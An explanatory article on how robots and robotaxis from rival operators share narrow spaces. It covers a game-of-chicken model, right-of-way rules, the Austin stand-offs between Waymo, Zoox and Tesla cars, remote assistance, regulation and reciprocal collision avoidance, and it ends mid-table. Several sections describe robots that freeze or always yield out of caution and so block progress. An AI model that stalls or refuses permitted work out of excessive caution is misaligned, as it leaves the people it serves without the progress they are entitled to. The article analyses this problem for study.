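# Coordination and conflict between robots of rival operators

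## What changes when robots answer to different owners

Robots of different operators now share roads, airspace, sea lanes, orbits and hospital corridors. An operator is the company, agency or state that runs a fleet of robots and sets its goals and software. These robots often need a shared resource, such as a lane, a lift or a volume of air, that they cannot all use at once. Engineers have good methods for dividing shared resources among robots with a single owner, but most of these methods stop working when there are two owners. The simplest example of why is two robots meeting at a passage wide enough for one.

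Suppose first that one company owns both robots. Its planning software has the map and each robot's position and destination, and it controls both machines. It can treat the building as a network of places, let each robot move or wait at each time step, and search for routes that never put two robots in the same place at the same time. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how robots get through doorways, corridors and corners, describes a widely used algorithm for this called conflict-based search. The algorithm first plans each robot's route as if the other did not exist. If both routes need the passage at step 12, it creates two branches, one barring the first robot from the passage at that step and the other barring the second. It replans the barred robot's route in each branch and continues from the branch with the lower total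 travel time until no clash remains. One robot waits a few seconds, and the same company bears the delay whichever robot it is.

Chandra and colleagues describe the classical form of this problem as centralised, fully observed and fully cooperative, with one cost function for the whole group. When two robots have different owners, none of these conditions holds. No program has authority over both robots. Each operator sees only what its own sensors pick up, not the other robot's destination or planned route. The companies have no agreed way to weigh a minute lost by one against a minute gained by the other. The robots may also have no message format in common, so an operator willing to share its plan may be unable to send it. Neither engineering team knows how the other team's robot will respond to a given move.

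Most research assumes that this last difficulty doesn't arise. Chandra and colleagues sort existing methods into two groups by how far the robots cooperate. In both groups the robots run identical algorithms, and the groups differ only in whether the robots' cost functions also match. In one method from the survey, robots that detect a jam exchange their positions, and each then sets up and solves the same small planning problem alone. Because each runs the same solver on the same data, they all arrive at the same plan without a central computer.

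Messages are less essential than that example suggests. Alghamdi and Park (2025), in *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors*, treat the corridor as a game among robots without central coordination or explicit communication. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) reports trials with small race cars, a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, in which the flow through doorways and hallways matched that of people. But those robots used the team's own controller, so the result doesn't show what happens when they meet another operator's robot.

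### Collision, deadlock and endless dodging

Two robots collide when the space one occupies overlaps the space the other occupies. In practice, engineers enlarge each robot's outline by a safety margin and count any overlap of the enlarged outlines as a collision.

A deadlock is a state in which each machine waits for another and none can proceed. Robots can also get stuck dodging each other, when both swerve to the same side, correct, and swerve to the same side again. People sometimes do this on a pavement, but they soon sort it out. *Frozone* (2020), a navigation method for crowds, treats halting and oscillating as two forms of one problem. Roboticists therefore ask for two properties, safety (no collisions) and liveness (steady progress towards the goal). The two are in tension, because a robot that never moves is very unlikely to hit anything but makes no progress.

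Chandra and colleagues trace both kinds of stalling to symmetry. Two robots that approach a doorway with the same abilities, information and incentives have two equally good solutions, one for each order of passing, and no basis for choosing between them. If they run the same deterministic program from mirror-image positions, they will compute mirror-image moves indefinitely. Separate ownership can accidentally help, because one company's robot may have a shorter timeout and go first. But this is unreliable, since two companies may well have picked the same timeout.

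Under the survey's formal definition, two robots are in conflict only if all their preferred routes clash over some stretch of time. If one robot has an equally good route around the other, it can take that route and there is no conflict.

### A shared mistake or a quarrel

A coordination failure is an outcome that all parties wanted to avoid and could have avoided by choosing compatible actions. A conflict of interest exists when one party's preferred outcome is worse for another. One encounter can involve both, because the first is a result and the second concerns what the parties want.

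*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between miscoordination and conflict. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it. Conflict is any outcome among parties with partly different objectives that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning another outcome would have made at least one party better off and none worse off. This definition is broader than the everyday one and includes depleted fisheries as well as wars.

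The passage is hard to place in these categories. Hammond and colleagues count two autonomous vehicles on one road as having nearly identical goals, because a crash would harm both far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit either. Yet they also require identical preferences over outcomes, and two operators who each want their own robot to go first have only symmetrical ones. By the strict wording, a stand-off at the passage is therefore a conflict. It seems more useful to say that the operators have a small conflict of interest over who goes first and a much larger common interest in somebody going. Putting numbers on the encounter shows how large each interest is.

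### The passage as a game of chicken

Suppose each robot either advances or waits. The choices are simultaneous, and neither operator knows the other's. If one robot advances and the other waits, the first loses nothing and the second loses 1, for a short delay. If both wait, each loses 2. If both advance, each loses C, where C is the harm from a collision and is larger than 2. Each cell below lists A's loss first.

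| | B advances | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A advances** | C, C | 0, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a game of chicken, a two-party game in which each party prefers that the other yield and the worst outcome is for both to advance. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. "A advances, B waits" is an equilibrium because B would lose C instead of 1 if it also advanced, and A would lose 2 instead of 0 if it also waited. By the same reasoning, "B advances, A waits" is another.

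If both parties wait, either would save 2 by moving, so this is not an equilibrium. A real deadlock can still last, because the robots follow their software, which may contain no rule for getting out of it.

With two good equilibria and no way to choose between them, strangers have no grounds for taking one role over the other. The natural case to examine is the symmetric equilibrium, in which both use the same strategy. It has to be a random one. Say that each advances with probability p. A party that advances then pays C whenever the other advances too, an average of pC. A party that waits pays 1 with probability p and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 − p. Random choice makes sense only if the two options cost the same, so

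pC = 2 − p, which gives p = 2/(C + 1).

For C = 99, each robot advances 2% of the time, so both wait in 96% of encounters (0.98 × 0.98). Each party's expected loss is 1.98 (0.02 × 99). The results for other values of C follow.

| Collision cost C | Each advances | Both wait | Exactly one goes | Collision | Expected cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 1.8 |
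| 99 | 2% | 96% | 3.9% | 0.04% | 1.98 |
| 999 | 0.2% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0004% | 1.998 |

As the loss from a collision grows, collisions become rarer, but so does orderly passing. A stand-off becomes almost certain, and the expected loss rises towards 2, the loss from a deadlock.

### What a rule or a signal is worth

A right-of-way rule settles in advance which party may proceed and which must yield. Under the rule, the party that proceeds loses nothing and the party that yields loses 1. Without it, each loses 1.98, so even a party that always has to yield is better off with the rule. Their combined loss falls from 3.96 to 1.

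Each party follows the priority rule purely out of self-interest. The party that must yield expects the other to advance, so it waits and loses 1 rather than advancing and losing 99. The party with priority expects the other to wait, so it advances. They may still argue beforehand over which of them the rule should favour, and each stands to gain exactly 1 by winning that argument.

A random signal that both parties can see removes even this grievance. If a light gives each party priority half the time, each loses 0.5 on average. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and traffic lights are the usual example. Each party still chooses for itself, but it bases its choice on the shared signal, and neither gains by ignoring it. Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev credit the concept to Robert Aumann's 1974 work.

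Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* considers defective traffic lights, where a green light no longer guarantees a red one for the crossing traffic. In the passage game, a robot with a green light should go only if the chance that the other also has green is below 2/(C + 1), the same figure as before. For C = 99, that is 2%. The worse a collision would be, the more reliable the signal has to be before a selfish robot will act on it.

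A right-of-way rule works only if both robots reach the same answer from it, which is hard to ensure when two operators use separate sensors. For example, "first to arrive goes first" fails when both robots log themselves as first. Rules that work well on their own can also conflict when different robots follow different ones. Driving works if everyone keeps to the same side of the road, whether left or right, but not if some drivers use each. Hammond and colleagues demonstrate this danger with language models trained on two countries' driving customs.

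A robot with priority must also yield if another robot is already in its way. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a proposal for mathematical safety rules, states that "right of way is given, not taken", so a car must brake if someone without priority enters the road at a safe distance. In the passage game, once the other robot is inside, stopping lowers a robot's payoff by 1 and insisting lowers it by 99. A party that moves early and visibly can therefore take the passage from the rightful holder. The rule alone does not prevent this, so a penalty from outside the game is needed.

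### The price of caution

An operator might avoid all this by programming its robots always to yield. Against a bold opponent, the cautious robot lets the other advance and loses 1, well below 1.98. Against an equally cautious robot, it ends up in a stand-off every time. Each company can defend this policy on its own, and it may look excellent in tests against human traffic, but it fails completely when two companies adopt it. Roboticists already see something like this. Chandra and colleagues write that most robots in such tight spots do not move at all, in the interest of safety.

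People can also exploit the policy. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) worried that pedestrians and human drivers would dominate vehicles programmed to avoid accidents. A machine that yields to everybody makes little or no progress, which is known as the freezing robot problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an earlier argument that even a robot with perfect predictions of everyone else's path gets stuck if its software has no model of cooperation. It treats those paths as fixed and finds every gap closed, although people would make room if it started to move.

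Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried the opposite policy on a real vehicle. Their controller sometimes refuses to yield, so that the other party can't count on it yielding. It treats the encounter as a sequence of small games of chicken. On each turn, the vehicle and the pedestrian each choose to go slow or fast, and the software solves the sequence backwards from the possible endings. The chance of yielding rises as the two get closer. Once one side has yielded and the other hasn't, the tie is broken and both go fast.

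In the test, 27 people made 20 crossings each. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested situations and the vehicle won 43%. A vehicle that always yields would have won almost none. However, the setting was very tame. The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second with a person aboard who could cut the motor, and the walkers had to take tiny steps. There were three emergency stops, and the people involved said they had been testing the person with the switch.

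Between two robots, the approach also causes too many collisions. The symmetric equilibrium at C = 99 produces one in 2,500 encounters, a rate no operator of a large fleet could defend. Soni and Fox suggest that with pedestrians the threat of a near miss may substitute for a collision, because people dislike a machine that comes too close. Delivery robots feel no such discomfort, so that substitute isn't available between them.

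### Where the model stops

The calculation covers a single encounter in which each robot chooses once. Real robots that both wait can try again. If they kept the same odds at C = 99, about 25 rounds would pass on average before either moved, and that first move would be a collision one time in 99. Operators who knew that more rounds were coming would choose different odds, which is why Soni and Fox solve the sequence as a whole. Fleets also meet again the next day, so operators could settle into taking turns, or they could learn whose robots always back down.

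It also assumes that both sides know what each would lose in a collision. In the symmetric game, each party's odds of advancing were set to make the other indifferent between advancing and yielding. If A would lose 99 in a collision and B only 9, the same reasoning gives A a 20% chance of advancing and B a 2% chance, so each operator needs the other's figure to set its own odds. If each used its own figure instead, A would advance 2% of the time and B 20%. A would then do better never to advance, and B always to advance. As the two adjust their software, the operator with more to lose ends up yielding every time, which gives every operator a reason to appear careless about damage. Estimates of these losses can also be badly wrong. Soni and Fox set their vehicle's controller to treat a collision as equivalent to 100 seconds of delay, but the pedestrians' behaviour best fitted a figure of 3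 seconds.

Finally, the game has only two players, and a rule that decides who goes first in any pair may not do so in a larger group. For example, if four cars reach a crossing at once from four sides and each must give way to the car on its right, all four wait. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") reported that three driverless taxis, each from a different company, blocked one another on a narrow street in Austin, Texas.

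## Robotaxis from three companies on one Austin street

The three taxis belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet; Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon; and Tesla, whose two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street*, from the Washington State radio station 610 KONA, dates the meeting to October 25, 2026, when a Formula 1 race had brought extra robotaxis onto the streets.

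World Journal gives the fullest description of the video. Parked cars lined both sides of a narrow street. The Cybercab and the Waymo were heading the same way, but the Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car and the Waymo was in the middle of the road. A Zoox coming from the opposite direction then met the Waymo head-on. The Zoox reversed a little at a time until a parked car blocked its way. The Waymo stayed close to the Zoox and didn't change course, although there already seemed to be enough space to drive past. The video does not show whether the cars later got free.

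iFeng's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user-uploaded article on the Chinese news site, reports that a different car reversed. Citing the person who filmed the scene, it says the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up to make room and then moved forward again, without clearing the jam. 610 KONA reports that the Waymo drove around a stopped Cybercab and then met a Zoox in its path, which fits World Journal's sequence better. Both cars may have reversed at some point. All three accounts rely on clips and social media posts, and none includes a statement from Waymo, Zoox or Tesla. The companies' sensor logs would settle which cars reversed.

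If World Journal is right, the stand-off differs from the game of chicken, in which the trouble ends as soon as one side yields. The Zoox yielded by backing up, but the Waymo followed and the jam went on, because two cars nose to nose on a narrow street block each other just as much ten metres further back. One of them had to move sideways, either into a gap between parked cars or around the other.

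One commenter guessed that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its rear and was following it as it would any car ahead. The guess is plausible because Zoox's cars are bidirectional, according to Fox 7 Austin's *'Zoox' self-driving cars to roll out in Austin*, but nobody outside Waymo can check it.

### Earlier and later meetings

Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, a blog post about the October video, mentions that two-car "duels" had happened before. Thompson (2025), in *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react*, described one from July 2025 in Austin, where a Tesla and a Waymo met at a narrow opening in the road and the Tesla gave way after five minutes. Many viewers assumed, without evidence, that a remote operator had stepped in. A Tesla employee inside the car may also have helped, since Tesla did not begin offering limited rides without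 a safety monitor on board until January 2026 (Infobae, 2026).

In November 2026 a Cybercab got caught between two Waymos. Its passenger, Chase Dowling, said that one Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped facing the Cybercab, while the second came up behind. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces his photographs but does not report how the cars got out. By Dowling's account, the Cybercab clearly had the right of way because it was in its own lane, and it couldn't have reversed with a Waymo behind it. It could only wait for the two Waymos to resolve the blockage.

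Tesla has also published clips in which its cars handle such encounters well. Infobae describes two of them, from a website where Tesla presents its robotaxi safety report. In one, a Tesla stops completely in its lane while a Waymo swings wide on a right turn and comes partly into its path. In the other, at night, a Tesla brakes for a car from the self-driving company Avride that is merging too closely from the right. Neither Waymo nor Avride answered *Business Insider*'s questions. The clips show that a car can avoid hitting another company's car without receiving a message from it, but because Tesla chose them, they can't show how often its cars succeed. In both clips, only one car had to brake while the other kept moving, so they don't show how two cars that both brake would settle which goes first.

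### How one robotaxi deals with another

The companies keep the details of their software private, but the general method is common to the industry. Cameras and, on many cars, radar and laser scanners detect nearby objects. The software estimates each object's position, speed, size and type, and tracks its movement. It then forecasts where each object may go over the next several seconds, usually as a handful of possible paths with a probability for each. A planner generates many possible paths for the car, discards those that come too close to the forecast paths, and scores the rest for progress, comfort and compliance with traffic law. The car follows the highest-scoring path for a fraction of a second, then the software repeats the calculation.

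If no path passes the checks, the car slows down or stops. If it stays stuck, or the software can't classify what the sensors detect, the car asks a human for help. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo's remote assistance agents give advice but don't steer the car. Only a separate Event Response Team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle.

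Nothing in this sequence requires the software to identify the car ahead as a robot. The Waymo's software could treat the Zoox like any other vehicle and forecast its path with a model trained mostly on human drivers. Herger sees a problem here, because robotaxis behave erratically in different ways from people. A human driver who reverses for someone usually expects them to come through the gap at once, and will wave or flash the headlights if they don't. A robotaxi may reverse only because its planner scored that path slightly above standing still, and drive forward again a second later.

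### When every path looks unsafe

The stand-off resembles the freezing robot problem from the previous section, in which a planner treats people's paths as fixed and finds no way through. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named the problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), a paper about robots moving among pedestrians.

An invented example with cars shows how this happens. Suppose the space between two rows of parked cars is 6 metres wide. An oncoming car 2.1 metres wide drives 0.4 metres from the parked cars on its side, which leaves 3.5 metres free. The robotaxi is also 2.1 metres wide and needs 0.3 metres of clearance on each side, so it fits, with 2.7 metres needed in total. But the oncoming car might not hold its line, so the software allows for it to drift 0.2 metres towards the middle for every second of the forecast. The guaranteed free space shrinks to 2.7 metres after four seconds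 and 2.5 metres after five. If the two cars would draw level in five seconds, the planner finds no safe path and the robotaxi stops.

Better forecasts would solve this case, but even a perfect forecast can leave the robotaxi stuck. Suppose the oncoming car is in the middle of the same street, and the forecast, which is correct about the car's present course, predicts that it will stay there. That leaves 1.95 metres on each side, which is too narrow for the robotaxi to pass. The robotaxi could pass if the other driver moved over, as most drivers would on seeing it approach.

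To solve this, Trautman and Krause forecast everyone's paths together, including the robot's. Their model starts with a separate forecast for each party, then gives a very low probability to any combination of paths in which two parties come too close at the same moment. In some of the remaining combinations, a pedestrian steps left while the robot goes right. The robot follows its path from the most probable combination. In tests on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, the planner did about as well as the real people or better.

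Waymo's researchers have published joint forecasting models, such as *MotionLM* (2023), so Waymo's cars may not have the 2010 form of the fault. A joint model can still fail if it has learned from human drivers how others make room and the oncoming car makes room differently.

### A safe distance, and no duty to move

Engineers often add a separate set of safety rules that the planner may not break. The mathematical proposal from 2017 that gave the rule "right of way is given, not taken" is the best known. Its name is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and it comes from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. Its core is a minimum distance between two cars. For one car following another, this is

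d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B.

Here v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car, and ρ the time the rear car needs to respond. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at rate B, while the rear car accelerates at rate a during its response time and then brakes at a gentler rate b. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

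Suppose both cars travel at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The distance is then 5 + 0.25 + 15.1 − 6.25, or about 14.1 metres.

When two cars face each other, both have to stop, so the rule adds their stopping distances. With the same values, even a stationary car adds 0.375 metres, because it might start to move during its response time. Two stationary cars nose to nose therefore need 0.75 metres between them. If they are a metre apart, they can stand there indefinitely without breaking the rule, and no other rule in the proposal obliges either car to move. If the Zoox reverses by a metre, the distance rule lets the Waymo creep forward into most of that metre.

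The software needs something else to end the wait, such as a priority rule, a time limit after which one car tries a different manoeuvre, or help from a person.

### Three cars with one owner

Waymo's cars have blocked one another with no competitor's car involved. On December 6, 2025, two empty Waymos touched while making multi-point turns on a dead-end street in San Francisco. Waymo called it "minor contact at low speed" in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. A third Waymo, coming downhill, couldn't get past, and residents couldn't leave their driveways. According to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street*, a worker in a safety vest opened the driver's door of the car that stood sideways across the road. That car then backed up by itself, and another drove away uphill.

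A single owner could in principle have planned all three routes together, as the warehouse-style search in the previous section does for robots in one building. But a company that owns all the cars may still have each one plan alone, which makes sense on public roads, where nearly all other traffic belongs to somebody else. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspected that this contributed to another Waymo jam that month, since an approach that treats each car as independent has difficulty clearing several that block one another.

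In 2024, Waymo's cars honked at one another at four in the morning in the company's crowded San Francisco parking lot, as IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces* recounts. Waymo had programmed them to sound the horn when another vehicle reversed too close. The horn was meant to warn human drivers, and Waymo had not expected its own cars to set it off so often.

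Common ownership did make the honking easier to fix. Waymo changed the software and the honking decreased. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KTVU that engineers can send a correction to every car in a fleet at once. After the stand-off in Austin, Waymo could have changed only how its own cars react to a reversing Zoox. Zoox controls how its cars reverse, and it could alter its software the next week without telling anyone.

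### When the people who help are overwhelmed

Remote assistance usually resolves deadlocks that the software can't. Waymo reports in *Advice not control* (2026) that it has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about 43 cars, which works only if few cars need help at once.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo ran about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many of them stopped and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service that evening. Its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is right. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and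 that a concentrated spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars stood in the road while waiting for an answer.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help per hour, at random times. About 17 agents are then busy on average, so 70 are plenty. If a power cut makes 300 cars request help within the same minute, the last of them waits more than four minutes, even if all 70 agents handle nothing else. The stopped cars also get in the way of other cars, which then request help too.

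Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure". Smith suggested other possible causes, including a loss of wireless contact and a poor system for ranking the requests. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order.

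Waymo learned from the blackout that in some places and at some times a car should trust its own judgement and proceed without a reply, according to its attorney Allison Drutchas, quoted in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*. That is sensible at a dark crossing, where drivers can follow the four-way-stop rule. It would be riskier on a narrow street where two stationary cars have no such rule to follow and might both set off at once.

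Getting the cars to move in the right order is harder when they belong to three companies. The car that has to move first may be a Zoox, while the request at the top of the queue is Waymo's. Each company's agents can advise only their own car, and there is no publicly known direct line between the companies' assistance centres. If two agents each advised waiting for the other's car, they would prolong the deadlock.

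Outsiders know little about how often agents step in. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained about this in a February 2026 letter to Waymo, one of seven that the Massachusetts senator sent to self-driving companies, including Tesla and Zoox. His inquiry later found that the communication delay between car and agent varied by company. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office pointed to a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* describes an Austin case under federal investigation, in which a Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus in January 2026 and sent an agent a request for help. The agent gave a wrong answer, and the car drove around the bus.

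### Messages between cars

Two cars that could exchange even a little data would need less human help. SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, sorts such exchanges into four classes in its document J3216. The October stand-off shows what each class would add.

| Class in J3216 | What the cars exchange | What it could have done in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Status-sharing | Position, speed and what the sensors detect | Told the Waymo which end of the Zoox was the front, and shown it any parked car hidden behind the Zoox |
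| Intent-sharing | A planned manoeuvre | Let the Waymo know how far the Zoox meant to reverse |
| Agreement-seeking | A proposed joint manoeuvre, which the other may accept or refuse | Let the Zoox offer to stand still while the Waymo drove around it |
| Prescriptive | An instruction from an authority that the car must follow | Let a police officer order one of the cars back |

J3216 only defines terms. To cooperate, cars also need a message format, a radio band and a way to check that a message comes from the car it describes. SAE has a format for the simplest class of cooperation, in which a car broadcasts its position, speed and direction about ten times a second, and a more recent standard, J3186, for sharing and coordinating manoeuvres. No federal rule requires cars to use either. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed requiring basic vehicle-to-vehicle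 radios in new cars but later withdrew the proposal.

iFeng's article states, without giving a source, that the three companies' cars cannot communicate with one another. That is probably right, since none of the three has announced a shared channel. Each also has little reason to build one alone, because a car that proposes manoeuvres gains nothing if no other company's car can answer.

Messages would not remove the conflict of interest either. An operator could program its cars to refuse every proposal that would delay them. A car may also change its plan a second after announcing it, so the car receiving the message still has to keep a safe distance. But when both cars mainly need to get moving and only lack a common plan, as seems to have been the case in October, a single accepted proposal would be enough.

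### What Texas requires

Texas has barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017. State lawmakers later told the Department of Motor Vehicles to write further rules, which were due to take effect in May 2026, according to KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that companies must now register with the state, draw up emergency plans with local police and take part in a public feedback portal. Centrum.cz reports that the owner or permit holder is responsible for traffic violations while the automated system is driving, and that the department can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit.

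These duties concern each company separately. When their cars meet, the ordinary traffic code applies. It requires oncoming drivers to keep right and leave each other half of the road as nearly as possible, but it doesn't specify who must reverse when half the road is too narrow. California's code does specify this for hills. When two vehicles can't pass on a slope, the one going down must yield and, if necessary, back up to a wider place. A rule like this would suit robots well, because both cars can measure the slope and reach the same answer. It wouldn't help on a flat street, where legislators would have to choose some other difference, such as which car is nearer to a gap.

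An unresolved stand-off can also affect people unconnected to either company. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in downtown Austin. Local officials told KSAT that this did not significantly hinder the response, and a police officer moved the car within two minutes of reaching it. The officer could move it because a Waymo Jaguar has a steering wheel. The Cybercab and the Zoox have none, so police who find them stuck facing each other must rely on the companies to move them.

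California has gone further on response times. According to Centrum.cz, rules in force since July 2026 give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from the emergency services and require cars to leave an area within two minutes if the authorities close it off. A five-minute stand-off like the one in July 2025 would break the two-minute limit if it happened in a closed-off area.

### What would give a rate

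The videos show that such stand-offs happen, but not how often, because people film and share the strange encounters. More videos in late 2026 need not mean that the software got worse, since the number of meetings between robotaxis has also grown quickly. Texas Public Radio reports that Tesla had 42 automated vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, while Waymo added 771 in six months. If cars spread over the same streets at random, the number of meetings between two fleets rises with the product of their sizes, so Tesla's growth alone would have multiplied its meetings with Waymo by about 36. The real figure may be quite different, since the two companies serve different areas and not every registered car is on the road.

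Federal crash data are of limited help. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. The form's categories for what the car hit include passenger cars, buses and pedestrians, but not other automated vehicles. An analyst can still identify a crash between two companies' cars by matching their reports, if both file one, or from the written description, which may name the other company unless the reporter withholds the text as confidential. Companies don't have to report a stand-off in which the cars never touch. The City of Austin's dashboard lists reported incidents but doesn't count uneventful meetings, so it can't be used to calculate a rate either.

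A useful record would include every time two automated cars from different operators met on a stretch too narrow for both to drive through unless one adjusted. It would give the time until both cars were moving again, and whether the software, a remote agent or someone on the spot ended the wait. The same measurements for meetings between a robotaxi and a human driver, and between two cars of one fleet, would show whether separate ownership makes stand-offs worse. Even 3,000 independent meetings without a stand-off of more than, say, 30 seconds would let analysts be about 95% confident that the true rate of such stand-offs was below one in 1,000. The companies already log most of the data needed, but each holds the logs of only its own cars.

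## Collision avoidance that relies on the other robot doing its share

Two robots with no common message format can still measure each other's position and velocity, and several widely used avoidance methods need only those measurements. These methods work very well when every robot runs them, because each robot makes only part of the correction and leaves the rest to the other. When another company programs the other robot, there is no guarantee that it will make its part of the correction.

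### The velocities that lead to a crash

These methods start from the velocity obstacle, which Paolo Fiorini and Zvi Shiller introduced in the 1990s. For robot A, the velocity obstacle of robot B is the set of velocities that would make A hit B if B kept its current velocity. A picks the velocity outside this set that is closest to the one leading straight to its goal, and keeps recalculating as it moves.

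Treat both robots as discs and let r be the sum of their radii. Let p be the vector from A's centre to B's, and w be A's velocity minus B's. The robots collide within the next τ seconds if

|p − tw| < r for some time t between 0 and τ.

The values of w that meet this condition form a cone with a rounded tip. A longer time window τ makes A react earlier, but it also rules out more velocities, and in a crowd it may rule out all of them.

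Suppose two robots of radius 0.5 metres approach head-on at 1 metre per second each, with their centres 5 metres apart. On this course their centres would meet in 2.5 seconds. To avoid a collision, the centres must pass at least 1 metre apart, so the robots' relative velocity has to change by 0.4 metres per second sideways.

### Why two full corrections are too many

If B could not steer, A could pass safely by adding 0.4 metres per second of sideways speed. But if B runs the same program, it also moves aside at 0.4 metres per second, in the opposite direction, and the relative velocity changes by 0.8. At the next step, each robot calculates that the other's swerve alone is enough to prevent a collision. Its original velocity is allowed again, and it chooses that velocity because it leads straight to the goal. This puts both robots back on a collision course, and the cycle repeats.

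Unlike the dodging on a pavement described earlier, this can happen even when both robots pass on the same side from the start.

In 2008, van den Berg, Lin and Manocha proposed a simple remedy in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*. Each robot takes the average of its current velocity and a velocity outside the other's velocity obstacle, so in the example each one changes by 0.2. The paper proves that the old velocities are still forbidden after both robots do this, so neither turns back. The proof of safety requires both to pass on the same side, which they will do if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one.

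The full program departs from those conditions. Each robot samples 250 velocities and penalizes each one more the further it is from the preferred velocity and the sooner it would cause a collision. The robot then takes the velocity with the lowest penalty, which in a crowd can lead to a collision later. The evidence that the method works in crowds therefore comes from simulations. In one, 12 discs, all running the same program, started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. Their paths were chaotic with plain velocity obstacles, but with the new method they were smooth and no discs collided.

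### ORCA's half-plane

In 2011, van den Berg, Stephen Guy, Lin and Manocha published a refined version called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA. It replaces the cone with a straight line that divides A's possible velocities into permitted and forbidden halves. A velocity v is permitted if

(v − (a + ½u)) · n ≥ 0.

Here a is A's current velocity, and u is the smallest change in the relative velocity that brings it to the edge of the velocity obstacle. The vector n is the unit vector pointing outwards from the obstacle at that point. The dot product measures how far v lies beyond the line, so A must change its velocity by at least half of u in the direction of n. B has the same condition, with its own velocity b in place of a and the signs of u and n reversed. If both robots meet their conditions, the two changes add up to at least u.

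In the example, u is 0.4 metres per second to A's left, so A needs a leftward speed of at least 0.2. Each further neighbour adds another condition. A then chooses, from the velocities that satisfy every condition, the one closest to its preferred velocity, which a computer can find very quickly. If no velocity satisfies them all, A takes the one that violates them by the least.

### When the other robot never moves

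The ½ in the formula reflects the reciprocity assumption that the other machine will do its share of the avoiding. If B keeps going straight, A's first change of 0.2 leaves 0.2 of the required 0.4 still to make. A makes half of the remaining change at each step, so its changes are 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on. After four steps they total 0.375, so A does nearly all the avoiding, but late.

This calculation ignores the fact that the robots keep getting closer, which leaves A less time and raises the sideways speed it needs. If A recalculates every half second and both robots keep their forward speeds, the sideways speed it needs rises from 0.40 to 0.60 metres per second, while its actual sideways speed rises from 0.20 to 0.53. When the robots draw level, A has moved 0.97 metres aside instead of 1, and the two discs overlap by 3 centimetres. If A recalculates every quarter second, the overlap shrinks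 to about a millimetre, which any sensible safety margin would cover.

A late sighting is much more dangerous. If A first detects B one second before they would meet, even with quarter-second updates it has to reach a sideways speed of 1.33 metres per second, which is faster than it was driving, and it still falls 6 centimetres short of the sideways distance it needs. Two cooperating robots could have avoided the collision by each moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second.

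### Shares that do not add up

Van den Berg and colleagues also allow for priorities, with one robot taking a larger share of the correction than the other. The two shares must add up to 1, which is easy to arrange when one engineer sets both. Two companies would set them separately, and neither could read the other's setting.

With the geometry fixed again, each step multiplies the gap by 1 minus the sum of the shares. A negative gap means the robots have swerved further than necessary, and each then moves back towards its preferred path according to its share.

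| A's share | B's share | Gap after one, two and three steps (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
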